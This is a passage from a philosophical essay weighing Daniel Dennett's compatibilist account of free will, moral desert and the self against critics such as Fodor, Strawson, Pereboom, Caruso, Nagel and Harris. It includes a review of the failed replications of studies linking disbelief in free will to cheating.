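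Lemos grants that Kane's view has the awkward consequence that we can never know who is responsible. He finds too little evidence that we have free will, but thinks there are moral and practical reasons to live as if we did. Dennett invites him to drop the "as if", because he thinks moral competence and membership of a fair society are enough for free will.

### The freedom people wanted

Jerry Fodor, who had disagreed with Dennett about beliefs, reviewed *Freedom Evolves* in the London Review of Books. He compared compatibilism to a meal that isn't quite what you ordered and leaves you hungry half an hour later. He accused Dennett of "bait and switch". He also imagined Bishop Berkeley assuring Dr Johnson that the stone Johnson had just kicked was perfectly real but not quite what he thought it was, because it was an idea.

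Fodor thought Dennett's account depended on instrumentalism. If being an agent only means that others can predict your behaviour by treating you as one, then it doesn't matter how that behaviour comes about, and determinism is no threat. But Fodor said that whether he was an agent was a fact about him, not about his interpreters. He asked whether he could make somebody free just by changing his perspective on her behaviour.

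Dennett had encouraged this reading by writing that evolution produces more and more of something that "looks for all the world like avoidance". But on his view of patterns, the answer to Fodor's question is no. A pattern in the Game of Life either moves out of the way of approaching gliders or doesn't, whether or not anybody is watching. When Harris made the same accusation of bait and switch, Dennett replied that he had openly corrected the popular idea of a person before showing that people, correctly understood, can be free. It is fair to say that he defends something different from the popular idea, but he did tell readers he was changing it.

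Fodor wanted the freedom that tradition gives to Eve, who could have bitten the apple or not, so that "even God couldn't tell which way she'd jump". He thought determinism was probably true, so he doubted that anyone has this freedom, but he preferred the bad news to a substitute. He also pointed out that Dennett hadn't shown the idea to be confused. If such freedom needs a kind of causation that scientists haven't discovered, they may just not have discovered it yet. Dennett could reply that he would want Eve's freedom for playing rock, paper, scissors with God, but couldn't think of another use for it.

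Timothy O'Connor defends a more traditional view of free will. He opens *Pastoral counsel for the anxious naturalist*, his contribution to the *Metaphilosophy* symposium, by saying that a churchgoing philosopher will find the book more like a long sermon than a philosophical treatise, though he admires the preaching. In *Natural Freedom*, Dennett says that O'Connor's candid loyalty to traditional ideas reveals a deep disagreement about how and why to do philosophy. Dennett accepts that people can define kinds of free will that are incompatible with determinism, but denies that these kinds matter.

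John Martin Fischer, the third critic in the symposium, agrees with Dennett that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. But he thinks we can't dismiss the question of whether they could have done otherwise with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. When we make a decision, he says, we imagine several paths branching off from a single fixed past, and the benefits of a path matter to us only if we can "get there from here". Dennett's paths seem to start from slightly different pasts, so they may not be open to us.

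Dennett replied that he and Taylor had chosen to sidestep the argument from the fixed past instead of disposing of it, and that Fischer had the burden of proof. This reply is more modest than their remark about Logic 101, and more accurate, because changing what "could have" means doesn't show that an argument using the old meaning is invalid.

But Fischer's picture of decisions may not require what he thinks it does. The woman on the bus doesn't know which path is open to her and can't work it out from the past, so she has to think about what to do with the wallet. If determinism is true, she will return it partly because of that thinking, so having only one open path gives her no reason to stop thinking about it.

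## Whether anyone deserves blame

Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021) introduces Dennett's debate with Caruso through the case of an accountant who embezzles hundreds of thousands of dollars. When his employer catches him, he pleads that he grew up in poverty and deserves a break, but it turns out that he has done this before. By Dennett's standards, the accountant presumably acted freely, because he understood the rules, could foresee the penalty and would have left the money alone if he had known that auditors were watching. Sceptics can accept all this and still deny that he deserves to suffer for it.

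Sceptics about moral responsibility deny basic desert, the kind that would justify punishing an offender even if the punishment did no one any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that they rule out retribution and the death penalty but think society may still restrain offenders, reform them and deter others.

### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson, who doubted that everyone has a life story, also gave one of the shortest arguments for scepticism. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it the Basic Argument. It goes roughly as follows:

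1. You do what you do, in the situation you are in, because of the way you are.
2. So true responsibility for your actions requires true responsibility for the way you are, or at least for some of your mental traits.
3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have intentionally made yourself that way.
4. You could only have done this by relying on values and preferences you already had, and you would have to be truly responsible for those too.
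5. That would take an endless series of earlier choices, which nobody can complete. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Perhaps the accountant decided at twenty to become ruthless. He made that decision because of ambitions he already had, and if he chose those, he did so because of something earlier. Eventually we reach his genes and childhood, which he didn't choose. Chance events in his brain wouldn't make him deserve blame either, so the argument holds whether or not determinism is true.

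Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that, if people had it, would mean it at least makes sense to suppose that God could justly punish some of them with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. Atheists can believe in this kind of responsibility too, and he thinks most people do. He imagines somebody on the steps of a shop, about to spend a last ten-pound note on a cake, when a collector for Oxfam shakes a tin. What happens next seems completely up to that person, and Strawson says it still seems that way even to people who accept his argument. In fifteen years, only two of his students rejected the argument, both of them religious.

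Dennett accepts the conclusion on this definition. In *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012), on a book by the sceptic Bruce Waller, he calls "guilt-in-the-eyes-of God" incoherent and says he is glad to be rid of it. But he rejects the second premise when it is applied to the kind of responsibility people need. When Caruso told him that our reasons and characters come from factors beyond our control, he answered "So what?" Children start with no control over what they become and gradually gain some, and he thinks this is enough for responsibility of that kind.

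The second premise is more plausible for some penalties than for others. It seems monstrous to torment someone for ever because of a character he didn't create. But a driver is unlikely to escape a parking fine by arguing that he didn't create his own character. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the requirement that people create themselves. For example, we may feel sorry for a cruel man when we hear about his childhood, but we don't usually ask about it before blaming him. If common sense is divided, Strawson can't rely on it for his second premise. A sceptic can reply that parking fines don't have to be deserved, because their purpose is to keep the road clear.

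### The history of a brain

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, describes much of the history that Strawson leaves out. In *Determined* (2023) he traces an act back through the brain activity a second earlier, that morning's hormones, the stresses of recent months, adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and the culture of the person's ancestors. He challenges believers in free will to show him a brain that produced an act independently of all this. *On free will* (2023) quotes a profile of Sapolsky, according to which he considers free will a myth and thinks society will be more just once people accept this.

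Nobody will find such a brain, but Dennett never claimed that one exists. Sapolsky's biology supports Strawson's first premise and shows in detail why nobody creates his own character. But it can't establish the disputed premise, that people must create their own characters to deserve anything.

Sapolsky also points to conditions that people used to blame on the sufferer, such as epilepsy. Science has made us more humane toward people with these conditions. But we excuse a driver who has a seizure because no warning or reason could have stopped it, not merely because it had causes. The accountant's thefts had causes too, but a warning about the auditors would probably have stopped them.

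Sceptics can deny that anyone deserves blame without treating everyone as ill. *Singling Out the Agent*, another review of Waller's book, explains that he thinks people generally meet the compatibilists' conditions for responsibility, yet never deserve praise or punishment. Waller even accepts that we have free will. He and Caruso both need an argument that applies to competent people.

### Plum and the neuroscientists

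Derk Pereboom's argument starts with a case in which many people would excuse a competent killer. His *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017) describes the first of four cases in full and outlines the rest. In each, a man called Plum murders White for selfish reasons.

- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like signal. They press a button just before he starts to think about his situation, which makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been, and he decides to kill White.
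- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this eventually leads him to kill White.
- **Case 3.** Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4.** Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a universe where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

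Pereboom designed the first case to meet the usual compatibilist conditions. Plum often reasons selfishly, so he is acting in character. His desire to kill White is not irresistible, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. Pereboom then argues that Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him deserve it. So Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 4 either, and if determinism is true, we are all like Plum in Case 4.

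Some compatibilists say that Plum deserves blame even in Case 1. Dennett refuses to look for a sharp line between the cases, just as biologists don't look for the first mammal. He lists six conditions for belonging to what he calls the Moral Agents Club. A member is well informed, has fairly well-ordered desires, responds to reasons, is not under another agent's control, is punishable, and could have done otherwise in Dennett's sense. To be punishable, a member must have something to lose, which might exclude a robot with a backed-up memory and a body that engineers could repair forever. People can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

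This answers a demand for a sharp line, but Pereboom mainly wants to know what the relevant difference is. Biologists can't identify the first mammal, but they can say that mammals have hair and produce milk. In Case 1, Plum clearly fails only one of Dennett's six conditions, the one about control by another agent, so that condition has to explain why we excuse him.

Dennett thinks it does. On his account of control, the neuroscientists control Plum and his childhood doesn't, because only the neuroscientists can watch what he does and press the button again whenever they like.

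But suppose lightning strikes the empty laboratory and sends out the same signal. Nobody is controlling Plum now, and it would be odd to blame him for the murder if we excused him before. Dennett would do better to say that Plum is excused because the signal suddenly replaced reasoning that would have led him to spare White, and he had no chance to notice the change or resist it. This explanation covers both the lightning and the neuroscientists, and it distinguishes Case 1 from an ordinary murder.

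It doesn't excuse Plum in Case 2, where the programming has shaped him all his life. Dennett would probably have to accept that this Plum can be responsible, provided that he grew up able to notice his selfishness and question it. That is uncomfortable if the neuroscientists planned the murder from the start. But Plum could also be guilty, just as a hired killer is guilty along with the person who hired him. Readers who remain sure that Plum is innocent in Case 2 have a good reason to take Pereboom's conclusion seriously, though others don't yet have to accept it.

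### Does luck average out?

Caruso thinks that luck alone is enough to undermine desert. His argument, which draws on the philosopher Neil Levy, has three premises:

1. What people do depends on their characters and abilities, which come from constitutive luck, and on their circumstances at the time, which involve present luck.
2. When people improve themselves, their success depends on luck of one or both kinds.
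3. It is unfair to blame people for what comes down to luck.

In the debate with Dennett, Caruso imagines growing up in a country at war. At thirteen he could join one armed group, join the other, or refuse both and watch them massacre his family. He thinks most of us would become killers in that position, and Dennett agrees that he might have.

In *Elbow Room* Dennett argued that luck tends to average out. He described a race in which some runners start a few yards ahead because of their birthdays. The head start would be unfair over a hundred yards, but in a marathon later good and bad breaks would outweigh it. Waller called the averaging claim absurd, since a good start in life often leads to further advantages. Dennett answered with an imaginary population of 300 million in which early luck compounds for 3 million people and averages out for the other 99 per cent. He says society tries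 to make something like this true, for example through schools and the Boy Scouts, but he gives no evidence of how far it succeeds.

Even if early luck doesn't snowball, its averaging out isn't enough for Dennett's argument. Suppose two people toss coins, gaining a point for heads and losing one for tails, and one of them starts five points ahead. After a hundred tosses each, she has about a 64 per cent chance of being ahead. After ten thousand each, she has about a 51 per cent chance, so her head start hardly matters. But the standard deviation of the gap between them has grown from about 14 points to about 141. Later luck has outweighed the early luck, and whoever is ahead has done nothing to deserve it. Caruso similarly says he can't see how to "undo luck with more luck".

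Dennett agrees that it takes work and skill. He quotes Alex Bird, a British gambler who made a fortune on horse races and said that the harder he worked, the luckier he got. Caruso can reply that the capacity for hard work is also a matter of luck. Dennett says that someone who lacks it might have a persistent coach, or a brush with death that makes him more serious. But these are also luck, so they support Caruso.

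Dennett's better answer is that competent adults know about luck and can prepare for it. If they drive despite a forecast of black ice and hit someone, they can't blame everything on the ice. Strict liability laws go further and don't allow bad luck as an excuse at all, which Dennett says keeps pharmacists and crane operators careful. This explains why it is useful to expect people to manage their luck. But some people are much better at managing it than others, and people don't start out with equal chances of becoming good at it.

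### The responsibility game

Dennett therefore relies on a threshold of competence. People below it are not responsible, while people above it are, and society ignores most of the differences among them. In baseball, a ball hit 350 feet may count as a home run when one hit 348 feet doesn't. In most American states, nobody can drive before sixteen, however mature they are. Neither line exists in nature, but Dennett thinks both are fair because the people affected have good reasons to accept them and can argue for changing them.

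Dennett thinks competent adults take on responsibility in return for the freedom to sign contracts, make promises and run their own lives. They agree to accept penalties when they break the rules. If somebody signs a contract with a penalty clause, breaks it and refuses to pay, the state may eventually use force. He says the signer agreed to this by joining the system that makes contracts possible.

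Waller objects that agreeing to a game doesn't make it fair, since a tennis player might agree to play in ten-pound combat boots against an opponent in well-fitting shoes. Dennett answers that when almost everyone agrees to play, the rules are probably about as fair as anyone could make them. But in Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"*, Waller points out that someone who dislikes football can play backgammon, whereas the only alternative to society is to live as a hermit. David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

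Tom Clark, who runs the website that published the exchange, adds that games usually match players of similar ability and reset the score to zero each season. In life, people of unequal ability compete, and children whose parents did badly start at a disadvantage.

Dennett partly accepts this. Drawing on the philosopher Erin Kelly, he told Pereboom that a society can lose its moral right to punish people if it treats them badly enough. It may still have to lock up dangerous offenders to protect others, but it then owes the offenders some of what it denied them, such as education, health care and job opportunities. The accountant's poverty could matter for this reason, even if he understood exactly what he was doing.

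Actual consent therefore seems a weak basis for responsibility. Dennett can make a stronger case by arguing that people would have good reason to accept the rules, because they would be worse off without them. He challenged Waller to describe a better game. Waller admitted he didn't have one, but said that recognising the present system's unfairness was the first step toward designing one.

### What kind of desert is this?

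Pereboom defines basic desert as desert that does not rest on good consequences or on an agreement. Dennett appeals to both, so the desert he defends is not basic. He says so in his review of Waller, where he gives just deserts "an ultimately consequentialist role", meaning that good results justify them. He also rejects retributivism, the view that wrongdoers should suffer simply because they did wrong.

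In the foreword to Dennett and Caruso's book, Pereboom tests this with a case adapted from Immanuel Kant. A man on a remote island murders everyone else there. He can never leave or reform, and nobody will ever visit. If he still deserves punishment, he deserves it in the basic sense, because punishing him would protect nobody and no society remains whose rules it could uphold. Dennett's theory gives no reason to punish him. Kant also thought that a society about to dissolve should first execute its remaining murderers. Dennett admits that the murderers' suffering might be satisfying to watch, but says there would be no duty to cause it and perhaps even a duty to prevent it.

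In 2017 Pereboom objected that a penalty justified only by its expected results is just an incentive, and nobody deserves it. Dennett's comparison with sport suggests an answer, which Pereboom spells out in the foreword. A footballer who commits a foul deserves the free kick against him because of what he did. The rule exists because it improves the game, but the referee applies it by looking back at the foul and doesn't have to work out whether awarding this free kick will improve the game. Judges could likewise punish people for the crimes they committed, under laws that exist because of their good results.

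Dennett also gives the example of someone who makes a promise on Monday and breaks it by Friday. The complaint "But you promised me!" is about the past, and it makes sense even if people keep up the practice of promising because they need to rely on one another.

This seems to be a real kind of desert, but unlike basic desert, it depends on results. If the free kick rule made football worse, officials would have good reason to abolish it, and then nobody would deserve a free kick. Similarly, if society worked better without blame, Dennett would have good reason to give up desert. Caruso makes this point against him, and it makes much of their dispute a question about evidence.

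Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. Pereboom complains that Dennett's definition makes nearly everyone a compatibilist, including Pereboom himself. Dennett takes this as a sign that he has found a kind of free will nobody wants to discard. Clark would rather drop the phrase "just deserts", because people hear in it that an offender's suffering is good in itself. Caruso and Morris make that connection explicit by calling the basic kind of desert "retributivist desert". Their worry is partly practical, since a judge who talks about desert may impose harsher penalties than Dennett could justify.

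### What happens to the accountant

Caruso and Pereboom propose a model based on quarantine. Doctors may isolate someone with a dangerous infectious disease even though he isn't to blame for catching it. Similarly, society may detain a dangerous offender to protect others, without claiming that he deserves it. It must do him no more harm than protection requires and try to rehabilitate him, just as doctors must try to cure the patient. Caruso calls his version the public health–quarantine model because it also aims to prevent crime by reducing causes such as poverty, bad housing and exposure to violence.

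Neither side has passed sentence on the accountant, but their principles suggest how each would treat him.

| | Dennett | Caruso and Pereboom |
|---|---|---|
| Why act against him? | He broke rules that competent adults have good reason to accept | Other people have a right to protection |
| The money | Take it back and perhaps fine him | Take it back, with a fine if he can still live reasonably well |
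| His job | Ban him from finance | Ban him from handling other people's money while he remains a risk |
| Prison | A fixed term, if any, much shorter than is now usual in America | A short term at most, unless nothing milder would protect people |
| His childhood poverty | May reduce his blame, and society may owe him help | A cause to tackle, both in his case and in general |
| When it ends | When he has served his penalty | When he no longer needs restraining |

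The two treatments are surprisingly similar. In this case the quarantine model may even be milder, because an embezzler without access to other people's money is not very dangerous. Dennett would say the second offence matters because the man knew the rules and broke them again, while on the quarantine model it matters as evidence that he might do it a third time.

The models differ more for a violent man who might never become safe. Dennett argues that few people would swap a fixed punishment, followed by full restoration of their rights, for an indefinite quarantine. He also borrows the philosopher Stephen White's point that deciding whether an offender will do otherwise after his release is just as hard for a court as deciding whether he could have done otherwise. Under quarantine, the prisoner has to persuade the authorities that he has changed. The rule against unnecessary harm gives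 him some protection, but only if they can judge the danger accurately.

Dennett also asks whether we could detain people merely for having dangerous characters. We can quarantine patients who haven't infected anyone, so by the same reasoning an accountant with thieving tendencies might lose his job before he had stolen anything. A system based on guilt would spare him because he hasn't done anything yet. Sceptics can appeal to the right to liberty and to how poorly anyone predicts crimes, but the second safeguard would weaken if predictions improved.

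Dennett insists that taking away an offender's money and freedom against his will is punishment, whatever we call it. This seems hasty, because quarantine also takes away a patient's freedom without punishing anybody. The clearer difference is in what the court says about the offender. Pereboom still keeps a kind of blame here, which he understands as moral protest. On his view, the employer may tell the accountant that he did wrong in order to protect herself, repair the relationship or improve his character, but she can't add that he deserves to suffer.

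Dennett complains that opponents of blame rarely demand an end to honours and rewards. But Pereboom does have an account of praise, on which the owner of the wallet can thank the woman to encourage her honesty and celebrate what she did, without supposing that she deserves praise.

### Does disbelief do harm?

If the answer depends on results, it matters whether people behave worse when they stop believing in free will. Dennett told Clark in 2012 that there was mounting evidence that they do, beginning with Vohs and Schooler's work.

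In the first of their two experiments, published in 2008, thirty people read either Francis Crick's attack on free will or his passage about consciousness, and then did twenty sums on a computer. The experimenters told them that a glitch would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to do the sums honestly. Those who had read the attack on free will let more answers appear.

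Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), calculated the effect size as d = 0.88, which is large. The average difference between the groups was 0.88 times the typical spread within them. But the sample was only thirty people. If the groups were equal in size, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.6, so the true effect could have been very small or very large.

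The second experiment had 122 participants in five conditions. Some read fifteen statements supporting determinism, then paid themselves a dollar for each problem they claimed to have solved. They took more money than the other groups (d = 0.84).

Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to repeat these results in five studies with between 162 and 982 participants, and largely failed. In two of the studies, people read the Crick passages, took a fifteen-question test on paper and reported their own scores. Those who read the attack on free will were expected to cheat more, but if anything they claimed fewer correct answers than the comparison groups, averaging 9.52 against 10.34 in one study and 9.78 against 10.08 in the other.

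*Many Labs 5*, a replication by Buttrick and colleagues (2020), tested 621 people and found an effect on cheating of d = 0.076, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.082 to 0.22. This result is consistent with no effect and rules out anything close to 0.88. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists all three recorded attempts as failures.

These failures don't prove that disbelief is harmless, because the passages often produced no disbelief. In one of Nadelhoffer's studies, people who read statements against free will came to believe more in scientific determinism but no less in free will. Perhaps they were compatibilists without knowing it. *Many Labs 5* provides some more direct evidence, since participants who believed less in free will, for whatever reason, were no more likely to cheat.

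*Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* tested an earlier finding that people who have just read an attack on free will slow down less after making a mistake. The text weakened belief in free will about as much as in the original study, but it did not change how people reacted to their mistakes.

The broadest evidence comes from Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), who combined 145 experiments in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. They included 95 unpublished experiments, which matters because journals tend to prefer positive results. Such texts did reduce belief in free will, but there was little evidence that they affected behaviour once the researchers allowed for small samples and publication bias. Nautilus' *Do We Have Free Will?* describes the change in belief as small and temporary.

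So Dennett's empirical claim has lost most of its support. There is some evidence for Caruso's opposite claim, that belief in free will makes people more punitive. *Automatic or controlled* notes that several studies have linked belief in free will to favouring retributive punishment. But this correlation doesn't show that the belief causes the punitiveness. People who want to punish may be more willing to believe that offenders act freely, or a religious upbringing might encourage both attitudes.

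None of these experiments tests what would happen if a society gave up blame permanently. Reading a page of Crick is very different from growing up in a society where nobody is ever told they deserve a penalty. Dennett's claim that responsibility encourages parents to teach their children right from wrong could still be true, though he offers little evidence for it.

Waller points to hospitals and air traffic control, where staff report more mistakes when they don't expect to be blamed. Dennett accepts these results but says such systems depend on a background threat of punishment for people who abuse them. American aviation fits his description. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations.

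## Do these accounts explain or explain away?

Tom Clark complained that Dennett kept the phrase "just deserts" after giving up part of what people take it to mean. Critics say much the same about his work on the mind. According to Prospect, they renamed *Consciousness Explained* "Consciousness Explained Away", and Galen Strawson suggested prosecuting Dennett under the law against misleading descriptions of goods.

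The charge that an account explains something away can mean that it leaves out what it was supposed to explain, that it changes the subject while keeping the old word, or that it presupposes what it denies. One of these objections might hold against Dennett and Dawkins while another fails, and the answer for the self may differ from the answer for free will.

### The taste of chocolate

Nagel (2023), in *What Daniel Dennett gets wrong*, argues that Dennett leaves out the qualities of experience. When Nagel bites into a chocolate bar, he gets a pleasant taste of a particular quality, and he finds it undeniable that he is aware of that quality. According to Nagel, Dennett accepts only that we *believe* our experiences have such qualities, and tries to explain that belief.

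Dennett agreed that this was his method, which he called heterophenomenology. A scientist collects what people say about their experiences and tries to explain why they say and believe it, without assuming that it is true. The scientist might note that the woman on the bus reported a twinge at the photograph on the driving licence, and then explain why she believed she had felt it and how the process behind it helped send her to the owner's door. Nagel thinks this explanation would still leave out the twinge itself.

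The American philosopher John Searle asked his readers to pinch their left forearms. In a 1995 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the resulting pain is part of the data for any theory of consciousness, and that Dennett denies the data. We can usually be wrong about things because how they seem differs from how they are. But Searle thinks that when we ask whether a conscious state exists, the appearance *is* the reality. Dennett replied that consciousness would remain a mystery until somebody found a dead obvious intuition about it and showed that it was false. His candidate was the conviction that we know what we are talking about when we talk about "that feeling".

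One of Searle's examples helps Dennett somewhat. Searle accepts that neurobiology has refuted the common-sense belief that the pain of a pinched arm is in the arm. So people can be right that they are in pain but wrong about some of the pain's properties, and Dennett can say that they are also wrong about its special inner quality. Searle would presumably answer that a pain can exist without its location but not without its feel, and feeling another pinch would not settle which of them is right.

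Galen Strawson went further in *The Consciousness Deniers* (The New York Review of Books, 2018), calling the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. He accepts that reducing one thing to another doesn't normally abolish it. Chemists who reduce chemical processes to physical ones still believe in chemical processes. But he imagines a "Pizza-ist" who says that consciousness is just pizza. Since pizza exists, the Pizza-ist can say that consciousness exists too, but we know what experience is like and that it isn't pizza. Strawson thinks we can reject the claim that consciousness is just behaviour for the same reason. The comparison is a little unfair, because brain processes, unlike pizza, explain a good deal about why people say "ouch".

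Strawson added that if Dennett is right, nobody has ever really suffered. Dennett answered that of course consciousness exists, but it isn't what most people think it is. He rejected Strawson's claim that we know something fundamental about the nature of experience just by having it. He said that some people with cancer likewise think they know something fundamental about their disease because they have it, but they know only how it seems to them.

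In a rejoinder, Strawson quoted Dennett's statement in *Consciousness Explained* that we are all zombies, the competent but unfeeling creatures that Dawkins asked about. Dennett had added a footnote saying that it would be dishonest to quote this out of context. He thought that anything with all our abilities would be conscious in the only sense that makes sense. Strawson also quoted a 2007 paper in which Dennett wrote that "there are no real seemings". According to that paper, our judgements are about the qualities of our experiences in the way that Updike's novels are about Rabbit Angstrom, a fictional character.

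Dennett had also compared selves with Rabbit, but there he could point to a real pattern in what a person does. Here he seems to be saying that nothing fits the description, and Strawson understandably calls that a denial. The comparison with cancer is also weak, because a tumour can grow unnoticed for years, whereas it is hard to say what an unfelt agony would be. However, Nagel, Searle and Strawson mostly insist that something is left over once the brain and behaviour are explained, and Dennett is right that insisting is not an argument. The charge of omission remains open where experience is concerned.

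This matters more for the self than for free will. The self is supposed to own experiences, and if Dennett left experience out, his self owns only beliefs about it. The self is also supposed to persist through life and author acts, but neither depends on how chocolate tastes. Dennett did accept that free will has some connection with consciousness, since many people share the intuition of Strawson's father, the philosopher P. F. Strawson, that a free agent must act from conscious purposes. But a purpose that someone can report, question and abandon is conscious enough for that, whether or not Dennett left experience out.

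### Real magic

Dennett's general answer to the charge of explaining away was that a successful explanation has to leave something out. In *Consciousness Explained* he imagines people who learn that gold differs from silver only in the number of particles in its atoms, and who feel cheated because physicists seem to have explained away the goldness of gold. But if each particle had a little goldness of its own, goldness would still be unexplained. Dennett argued that a theory that explains consciousness must likewise build it from parts that are not conscious.

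Dennett's chapter in the collection by Baer and colleagues borrows a passage from Lee Siegel's book on Indian street magic. When Siegel told people he was writing about magic, they asked whether he meant real magic, by which they meant miracles. He said no, he meant conjuring tricks, and he remarks that "the magic that is real, that can actually be done, is not real magic". Dennett thought people judge consciousness and free will by the same standard. Once somebody shows how natural tricks could produce them, people decide the result can't be the real thing.

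This describes some critics well, including Fodor, who wanted a freedom that not even God could predict, but it doesn't describe Galen Strawson. He is a materialist who thinks physics tells us too little about the stuff of the brain to rule out experience being wholly physical. In the gold example, Dennett also assumes what he needed to show. Physicists can work out from the particles why gold is yellow, soft and heavy, so their explanation covers everything that anyone had noticed about gold. Dennett sketches why people *say* that chocolate tastes a certain way, but his critics deny that this covers everything they have noticed.

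Free will is a better case for Dennett, because much of what people want explained is a set of abilities. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley called us "conscious automata" who are free in the sense that we can often do as we like. Dennett admits that this freedom seems empty unless we can also choose as we like, and even like as we like. He thinks culture gives us these further abilities by teaching us to question what we want and to plan around the desires we can't get rid of.

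So Dennett adds something that Huxley left out. His account doesn't include the power to create one's own character from nothing, which Strawson's Basic Argument rules out. But an explanation isn't flawed for omitting a power that nobody has, provided its author says so.

Dawkins's essay on Basil's car is more open to the charge of explaining away. A "truer analysis" of a murderer that made no mention of agents would omit the difference between a man who can heed a warning and a car that can't. The charge doesn't apply to his biology in the same way, because he didn't offer it as a theory of the self. His biology explains why the parts of a body work together, and he left open how feelings come about.

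### Before the story starts

Menary doubted that his pain from the cricket ball could belong to a collection of narratives. In *Self and other*, the Danish philosopher Zahavi describes a different self to which it could belong. He accepts that the stories people tell help to make them who they are, but rejects the claim that a self is only a product of stories. In his view, someone who reads a page or looks at the moon senses, without thinking about it, that she is the one doing so. This sense is the minimal self, which Zahavi regards as more primitive than the self of the stories. It is part of how the stream of experience is organised, not a separate thing that watches the stream.

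A simple argument puts it before any story:

1. To tell the story of her life, a person must pick out certain experiences as her own.
2. She can't find out which ones they are from the story, because she hasn't told it yet.
3. So her experiences must already come to her as hers.

Zahavi finds support in the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who distinguishes a core self from an autobiographical one. Damasio's core self needs no language, reasoning or memory, and some animals have it. If he is right, a newborn baby or a man with severe amnesia can have a self without having a story.

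Dennett agreed that something comes first, and in *Consciousness Explained* he described a biological self that even a lobster has. Lobsters eat other lobsters, so a hungry one needs some way to tell its own claws from food. He treated this simple self as another abstraction, a principle that organises the animal's behaviour. That gives him an answer to the argument. A brain can keep track of which signals come from its own body without adding a feeling of "mineness" to each one. The woman on the bus never had to work out whose twinge she felt, because her brain had access only to her own.

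Some people with schizophrenia report that other people's thoughts occur in their heads. This might suggest that the brain adds the sense of "mine" and sometimes fails to. Defenders of the minimal self reply that these patients still know whose head the thoughts are in. On this reading, the patients have lost the sense of producing the thoughts but not the sense of undergoing them, so the minimal self remains intact.

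Zahavi seems right that narrative can't be the whole of the self, and Dennett's phrase "centre of narrative gravity" leaves out what babies, lobsters and people with amnesia have in common. Dennett can accept a minimal self if it is a pattern in how an organism keeps track of itself, but he must deny it if it is a built-in quality of experience. In that case, the argument returns to the chocolate bar example.

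### Cupid's arrows

Dennett explains his position on free will in *Freedom Evolves* with a story in which people believe they fall in love because an invisible flying god shoots them with arrows. When a scientist shows that there are no flying gods, some people conclude that nobody ever really falls in love. Others say that love is real but isn't what everyone thought it was. Dennett thinks we don't have free will if it has to come from an immaterial soul that shoots decisions into the brain, but that we do if it only has to be morally important.

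Dennett used the story to criticize the title of a friend's book, Wegner's *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), which he had read in draft and loved. To him, it was as if the killjoy scientist had called his book *The Illusion of Romantic Love*. Wegner also wrote that responsible, moral action is "quite real", so Dennett decided that they disagreed only about tactics. Dennett said that free will is real but not magical, while Wegner said that the magical kind is an illusion but that life goes on. Dennett conceded that it was not obvious which approach was better. Wegner's did make readers panic, and one commentator called his interpretations "terrifying". But the two must have disagreed about more than tactics, because Dennett also accused Wegner of clinging to a remnant of Descartes's inner self.

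Harris thinks Dennett's choice has a drawback too, because it leaves people confused. In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) imagines a world where almost everyone believes in the lost kingdom of Atlantis. Compatibilists comfort them by saying that Atlantis is real and is in fact Sicily. But people loved Atlantis because it was an advanced civilisation that sank beneath the sea, and Sicily didn't sink. Harris responds similarly to Dennett's point that sunsets survived the discovery that the earth moves. He says the sun survived but the belief that it circles the earth did not, and that free will is like that belief. He never denied that people think, try and choose.

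The Atlantis story is not a close match, because nobody has visited Atlantis, while everybody has met people who acted unprompted and people who acted at gunpoint, and has used the word "free" to mark the difference. The point about the sun is fairer. Dennett and Harris agree about what happens when someone returns a wallet but disagree about whether "free will" names the event or a mistaken theory of it.

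Dennett also compares free will to colour. He says that people have deluded ideas about colour, but that colours are real even though atoms have none. Harris (2012), in *Free Will and "Free Will"*, accepts this for colour, because apples go on looking red however closely we attend to them. He compares free will instead to the impression of seeing a whole room sharply at once. We see sharply only near the centre of our gaze, which keeps jumping about, and each eye has a blind spot. The impression disappears when we examine it, and he thinks the feeling of being free does too.

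But people don't conclude from this that they can't see the room. They learn that they see it by glancing around, which is the sort of correction Dennett recommends. Harris replies that if false beliefs about vision led drivers to run over pedestrians, giving "continuity" a new meaning would not be enough, and that false beliefs about freedom do comparable harm by making hatred and retribution look rational. This is a good reason to tell people plainly which part of the old idea is false, but it justifies dropping the term "free will" only if they won't listen otherwise.

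Dawkins concluded that we should eventually outgrow blame and responsibility, so he isn't keeping those words while changing their meaning, which is what Harris complains about. He did redefine "selfish", but he announced the definition. If Dennett is right, Dawkins's mistake was to assume that a partly false idea must be abandoned entirely.

### How wrong can people be about a word?

De Caro (2017), in *In Defense of Avuncularity*, observes that good philosophy often revises ordinary ideas. Galileo and Locke, for instance, argued that colours do not exist in the world as they seem to, and nobody accuses them of changing the subject. But some ordinary ideas are so mistaken that the words for them turn out to stand for nothing, and philosophers disagree about how mistaken an idea has to be for that to happen.

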